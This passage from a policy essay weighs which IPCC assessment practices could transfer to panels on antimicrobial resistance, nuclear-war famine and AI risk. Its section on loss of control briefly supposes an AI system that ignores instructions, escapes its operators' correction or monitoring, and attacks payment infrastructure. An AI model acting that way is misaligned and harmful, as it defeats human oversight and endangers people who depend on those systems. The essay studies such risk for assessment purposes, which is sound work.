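The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and Mila expects it to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York that May. The panel also plans shorter briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment. The Safety Report has instead followed the schedule of the international AI summits. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was an interim edition. The first full report followed in January 2025, before a summit in France, and the second in February 2026, before one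 in India.

Yearly reports suit a field in which test results go out of date within months, but the schedule is demanding for members who have other jobs. IPCC authors have several years to find the literature on a neglected region, while UN panel members have one year, and had about six weeks in 2026. When time is short, members are most likely to miss studies from poorer countries.

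## Which practices could transfer to catastrophic-risk and AI assessment

The IPCC practices most likely to work in catastrophic-risk and AI assessment are those that give researchers time, money and a job in their own country. Line-by-line government approval is the least likely to work. Both judgements rest on analogy with climate science, because nobody has tested these practices in either field. The closest thing to a trial is a planned UN panel on drug-resistant infections, whose designers could draw on a study of the IPCC's experience.

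### The panel on antimicrobial resistance

Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs that doctors and farmers use against them. It directly causes about 1.27 million deaths a year, according to a 2022 *Lancet* estimate cited in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026). In September 2024 the UN General Assembly invited four organisations covering health, food, the environment and animal health to set up an independent evidence panel in 2025.

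Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) wrote *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. They invited 28 people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it, and 14 took part in roundtables or interviews. Each roundtable participant named the lesson they thought most relevant, and the group discussed it. The study also draws on Hughes's research on the IPCC since 2008. The three presented a draft at a workshop in Lagos in April 2025 and revised it after comments.

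This method is a good way to collect experience, but it can't show that a practice caused the IPCC's successes or would work elsewhere. The researchers also chose participants for their knowledge of the IPCC, not of hospitals or farms.

They recommend that the people who must act on a panel's findings help to design it and take part in its assessments. At the IPCC, those people are mainly government officials. They also recommend planning from the start for low- and middle-income countries to take part, with travel funds, regional seats in the leadership, and training for delegates and authors. They warn that the choice of parent organisation affects which ministry handles nominations in each country. A panel run only by the World Health Organization might hear mostly from health ministries and miss the vets who know how farmers use antibiotics.

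However, formal membership does not guarantee that governments take part. About 120 governments attend IPCC plenaries, but Hughes and her colleagues report that only around 40 are active in decisions and approvals.

The panel's designers have followed this advice only in part. Their first draft, from 2025, included a decision-making plenary with government members, but the second, from November 2025, dropped it. Global Strategy Lab, a Canadian research group, and ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists, describe the new design (Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID, 2025). A committee of 30 independent experts would meet twice a year, decide by consensus and control the work programme and budget. Governments could suggest topics and observe.

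*Proposals for improving the Draft 1 of the Founding document*, a joint statement by organisations and individuals, welcomed the change as a step towards an expert-led panel but called the structure insufficient. Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID thought it protected scientific independence but might leave the panel without enough legitimacy or policy relevance.

The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, was more worried about who could afford to observe. Its *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025), by Viviana Munoz Tellez, notes that the draft guaranteed no funding for participants from developing countries. Governments that could pay for travel would therefore have more say over the work programme. Munoz Tellez suggested making every meeting hybrid. The two-week limit for governments to comment on the draft documents was also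 hard on small ministries.

The panel missed its 2025 deadline. In November 2026, Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026) reported that the four organisations had written the panel's terms of reference and rules for choosing members, and would establish it later that year. The panel has therefore produced no assessment that could show whether the borrowed practices work. A companion study, Edwards and Goh's *What the Independent Panel for Evidence for Action Against AMR Can Learn*, reviews six health panels in depth. It also draws lessons from existing bodies without testing them in a new one.

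### What the IPCC had in its favour

Five conditions seem to have helped the IPCC. This list is an inference from its history, and no study has measured how much each one mattered.

| Condition | Climate change | Food after a nuclear war | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public literature | Yes, with about 100,000 studies of impacts alone | Small; crop and trade data are public, war plans are secret | Growing, but companies hold much of the evidence |
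| Slow change | Over decades | The physics is stable; arsenals and trade change over years | Systems can change within months |
| Impacts people can observe locally | Yes | Harvests and food stocks, but not the cooling itself | Everyday use and failures, but little inside laboratories |
| Committed governments | 195 members and a treaty to inform | A large majority in favour, three nuclear powers against | Broad support for the UN AI Panel, but the United States opposed |
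| Long funding | Since 1988, though now in crisis | A panel due to report in 2027 | Yearly reports that rely on a few donors |

Where little research exists, an assessment can partly change that. Hughes and her colleagues write that the IPCC's existence significantly increased investment in climate research, and that authors who found gaps sometimes published papers together in time for the final report. Research on nuclear famine could grow in the same way. But where evidence is secret, more grants will not persuade a government to publish its target list or a company to release its internal tests. Citing a confidential laboratory result would also break the IPCC's rule that reviewers must be able to see hard-to-obtain sources.

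Amuasi (2025), in *Designing an AMR Scientific Panel*, argues that the IPCC's reports are too slow for fast-moving issues such as drug resistance, and recommends living reviews, which researchers update as new studies appear. Living reviews would suit AI even better, but they could make participation more unequal. An author with a heavy teaching load may be able to set aside time before a deadline every few years, but would find it much harder to keep up with a review that is continually updated.

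Much of the scientific case for including more countries depends on local observation. A hydrologist in Nepal can record floods, and a doctor in Lagos can record which antibiotics have stopped working. Nobody can observe an event that has never happened, so authors gain no special insight into how likely it is from where they live, though they can know a lot about how people there would cope.

The IPCC's reports also had an obvious use from early on, because governments agreed on a climate treaty in 1992, two years after the first report. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI has no power to make rules, so governments have less reason to study each draft of an AI assessment closely.

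Funding can be fragile even when governments agree that a problem is serious, as with drug resistance. In 2024 they pledged to cut deaths from it by 10% by 2030. Two years later, Fletcher reported that the UN bodies leading the work faced budget cuts and that a long-delayed follow-up meeting of ministers was planned for December 2026. The General Assembly had asked for a panel that used "existing resources", which makes it harder to pay for people who cannot afford to take part. Poirier (2026), in *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance*, names sustainable funding as one of the foundations the panel needs.

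### Food supply after a nuclear war

To estimate famine after a nuclear war, researchers work out how much smoke burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, how much that smoke would cool each region, how far harvests would fall and how much food people could still get. An author's nationality hardly matters for the physics of smoke, but it matters more for the later steps, which depend on what people grow, store and import.

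The best-known estimate of famine after a nuclear war, published by Lili Xia and colleagues in 2022, assumed that international food trade would stop and did not allow for farmers switching to crops that tolerate cold better. These are reasonable simplifications in a global model, but people who know a country's farming could improve on them.

In a hypothetical example, a country needs 100 units of food a year. It grows 60 units of maize and imports the other 40. After a distant nuclear war, imports stop and cold weather cuts the maize harvest by a quarter. Official statistics miss 12 units of cassava that families grow for themselves, which also fall by a quarter. The maize depends on imported fertiliser, and losing it cuts the remaining maize harvest by a fifth.

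| What the research team takes into account | Units of food available |
|---|---|
| Official maize figures | 45 |
| Maize and family cassava | 54 |
| Maize without imported fertiliser | 36 |
| Maize without fertiliser, plus family cassava | 45 |

The first and last totals are the same by coincidence, but the food is distributed differently. In the last case, families with cassava plots have some food, while towns that live on maize have a fifth less than in the first estimate. A government planning emergency reserves would need to know about this difference.

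A researcher in the country is more likely to know about the cassava and the fertiliser, though a foreign team could find out by asking the right people. The UN's nuclear-war panel could ask them through its consultations. Local experience also has limits. No farmer has worked through a nuclear winter, and habits that suit a bad year might fail in a far colder one, so local researchers and climate modellers would need to work on the estimate together.

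### Loss of control of an AI system

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot stop or correct. To judge how likely that is, assessors need to know what the most capable systems can do, how often they ignore instructions and whether the developer's monitoring would detect this. Much of this evidence is in training records, internal tests and incident logs, and companies largely decide how much of it to publish.

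A more varied author team would not solve this problem. A computer scientist cannot assess a test that a company keeps secret, whether they work in Kampala or Cambridge. Better access has to come from measures such as a legal duty to report serious incidents or agreements that let independent specialists test new systems. If only a few governments secure such agreements, their experts will know much more than everyone else on the panel. Giving access to the whole panel, or to a group chosen from several regions, would avoid that.

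Researchers outside the companies can still do some of the technical work. Some developers release their models for anyone to download, so a team with enough computing power can test them, including in languages the developers neglected.

An uncontrolled system could also do more damage in some countries than in others. Where most payments go through one mobile-money company, an attack on it could stop people buying food within days, while people who use cash would have more time. A government might find that its hospitals depend on a data centre abroad that it has no power to shut down, or that no official is responsible for contacting the company. Local experts are the best people to find such weaknesses.

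For AI, local knowledge mostly improves estimates of a failure's consequences and does less to show how likely the failure is. Someone who thinks loss of control would probably mean human extinction may see little point in collecting it, since no country would escape. That objection is strong for the worst case but much weaker for failures that a country could contain or recover from, and assessors do not know in advance which kind they will face.

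### Minimum numbers from developing countries

A minimum share of writers from organisations in developing countries is easiest to introduce where someone already appoints the team. If the chair of the International AI Safety Report reserved a quarter of the places on its writing team for them, their number would rise from one to about eight, and no government would have to vote on the change. The response to the UN AI Panel's open call suggests that a lack of interested people is not the main obstacle.

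Requiring every existential-risk project to include an African author could do more harm than good. The field has so few that the same people would get all the invitations and have little time for their own research. Selectors could avoid this by asking for the knowledge a report needs, such as crop science or experience of running a power grid, instead of a publication record on extinction.

They would also have to decide whether to base a minimum on citizenship or workplace. A citizenship minimum could leave a panel with few people who work in developing countries, so a workplace minimum, introduced after an open call, has a better chance of bringing in missing knowledge.

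The rule matters most when a body is new. The draft for the drug-resistance panel included a commitment to strive for geographic balance but let its secretariat pick the first experts. The South Centre objected that these experts would greatly influence how the panel developed.

### Paid time and research support

The evidence from climate assessments for paying authors is fairly direct, though it is mostly testimony. IPCC teams lost some authors from developing countries as the unpaid work grew, and an AI assessment that publishes every year could easily lose them the same way.

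Paying for authors' time need not be expensive. If ten researchers each earn $50,000 a year, paying for one day a week of their time would cost about $100,000 a year, plus their universities' overheads. Research support for AI assessments would cost more, because authors may need computing power and access to the latest models as well as journals.

The main objection to paying authors is that they may hesitate to offend their funders. A few foundations already fund much of the research on existential risk, and the richest potential donors for AI assessment are the companies being assessed. But leaving authors unpaid doesn't make them independent. Some members of the UN AI Panel already have possible conflicts of interest because of their employers.

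The money should therefore come from a pooled fund whose donors cannot choose the authors or see drafts early. It should go to the author's university in exchange for a written promise to reduce the author's teaching. Otherwise the university may take the money and leave the author with the same workload.

The location of support staff also matters. Nearly all the IPCC's technical staff used to work at the institutions of co-chairs from developed countries. According to Hughes and her colleagues, this led those institutions' scientific outlook and contacts to dominate the reports. The Safety Report's secretariat is in Britain and Canada, so it could have the same problem. It could try moving some posts to Africa or Latin America at little cost.

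### Places for early-career researchers

Two of the IPCC's working groups introduced chapter scientists in AR5, partly to teach them how assessments work. The IPCC also put its 2007 Nobel Peace Prize money into scholarships for scientists from developing countries. Similar schemes could have a large effect on catastrophic-risk research, which produces so few papers a year that ten new researchers would make a visible difference. Competition for chapter-scientist posts in AR7 suggests plenty of interest in this kind of work, at least in climate science.

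AI assessors have little time to train new assistants. The UN AI Panel had six weeks for its first report, in which a new assistant would have learned mainly routine tasks such as formatting references. Posts that last three or four years, across several reports, would be more useful.

Another risk is that the scheme trains people for jobs abroad. A young researcher from Nairobi who learns to test AI systems can earn far more at a company in San Francisco. The move may be good for that person and even for safety, but it does little for Kenya's ability to assess the technology. Funders could reduce the risk by arranging a job with a local university for after the placement. Nobody seems to have compared the careers of IPCC chapter scientists with those of applicants who narrowly missed out, so the long-term benefit is still an assumption, even in climate science.

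### Regional research networks

Latin American researchers built the DesInventar database by recording small disasters that international statistics missed. A regional network could record AI failures in a similar way, listing the place, system, language and harm for each event. Developers and regulators abroad are unlikely to hear about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in Tigrinya unless somebody nearby records it.

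The analogy with landslides is imperfect. Places with many small landslides are often at risk of larger ones, but it is uncertain whether everyday chatbot errors help to estimate the chance of losing control of a more capable system. The database would be worth having just to record everyday harms, and its organisers should not promise more.

For food supply, a network could keep national figures on grain stocks up to date and test cold-tolerant crops. It could also nominate authors and review drafts, as Hughes and her colleagues suggest for scientific networks in poorer countries.

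Such networks tend to shrink when a foreign donor leaves, as disaster researchers in Africa found. A network that worked only on nuclear winter or human extinction would be especially vulnerable, because a ministry with a limited budget has more urgent problems. The ministry would have a reason to keep funding a network that also helped after ordinary droughts and crop failures. The network would do best to start inside existing departments of agriculture, public health or computer science, where some staff already have permanent jobs.

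### Government approval

The main argument for line-by-line approval is that governments cannot easily disown what they have approved. In theory, this argument is even stronger for catastrophic risks, because only governments can reduce nuclear arsenals or force a company to switch off a dangerous system.

But approval by consensus would give a veto to the governments with the most to lose from a finding. These include the three nuclear powers that opposed the UN's study of nuclear war, and the United States, which opposed the UN AI Panel. A veto might persuade these governments to take part, or they might use it to delay reports for years, when even a few months' delay could make a report on AI useless. No case in either field shows which is more likely.

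A weaker form of government involvement looks more promising. Some participants in the roundtables run by Hughes and her colleagues thought governments would support a report if they could approve its outline and comment on drafts. The authors would then decide the final text. Officials who prepare comments also have to read the science and discuss it with other ministries, so they learn something even if the authors reject every suggestion.

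This would work only if small governments had the time and staff to comment. The organisers would need to give governments at least eight weeks, as the IPCC did for its report on cities, and offer briefings to ministries without a specialist. They should also publish every comment with the authors' reply, so that a government could show that the authors had ignored a good point.

### The debate over an IPCC for AI

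Calls for an "IPCC for AI" became prominent in 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran an AI company, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued in the *Financial Times* that governments needed an independent, expert account of what AI could do before they tried to regulate it. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues called in *Nature* the same year for an IPCC-like body for digital technology more broadly.

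The strongest reason for a permanent international body to assess AI is that most governments can't do it themselves. Without a shared source, a ministry in a poor country has to rely on companies that want to sell it something, or on those companies' home governments. A permanent body could also build expertise over time and show researchers which questions remain unanswered.

Sceptics can point out that the IPCC had decades of published climate science to assess. Specialists still disagree about how to measure some of the most serious AI risks, and an official consensus could hide that disagreement or become outdated before governments read it. Companies can also influence the conclusions by choosing which evidence to release. The more governments rely on a report, the more reason they have to fight over its wording, as happened at the IPCC when climate negotiations became more important.

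Both sides have a point, partly because they mean different things by "IPCC". Supporters usually want its authority and global membership, while critics worry about its slow cycle and political negotiations. According to *UN assembles first global AI panel, tapping Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an AFP report in Malay Mail, the UN AI Panel aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for climate change. The comparison describes the panel's ambition more than its design, since the panel is much smaller and faster than the IPCC and governments do not approve its text.

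The panel could still adopt some of the IPCC's lesser-known practices, such as detailed written procedures, outside review and published replies to reviewers. These would make its reports easier to trust without delaying them much. Line-by-line approval should wait until governments are negotiating binding rules on AI. An approved summary would then give negotiators findings that none of them could easily dispute, which might justify some delay.
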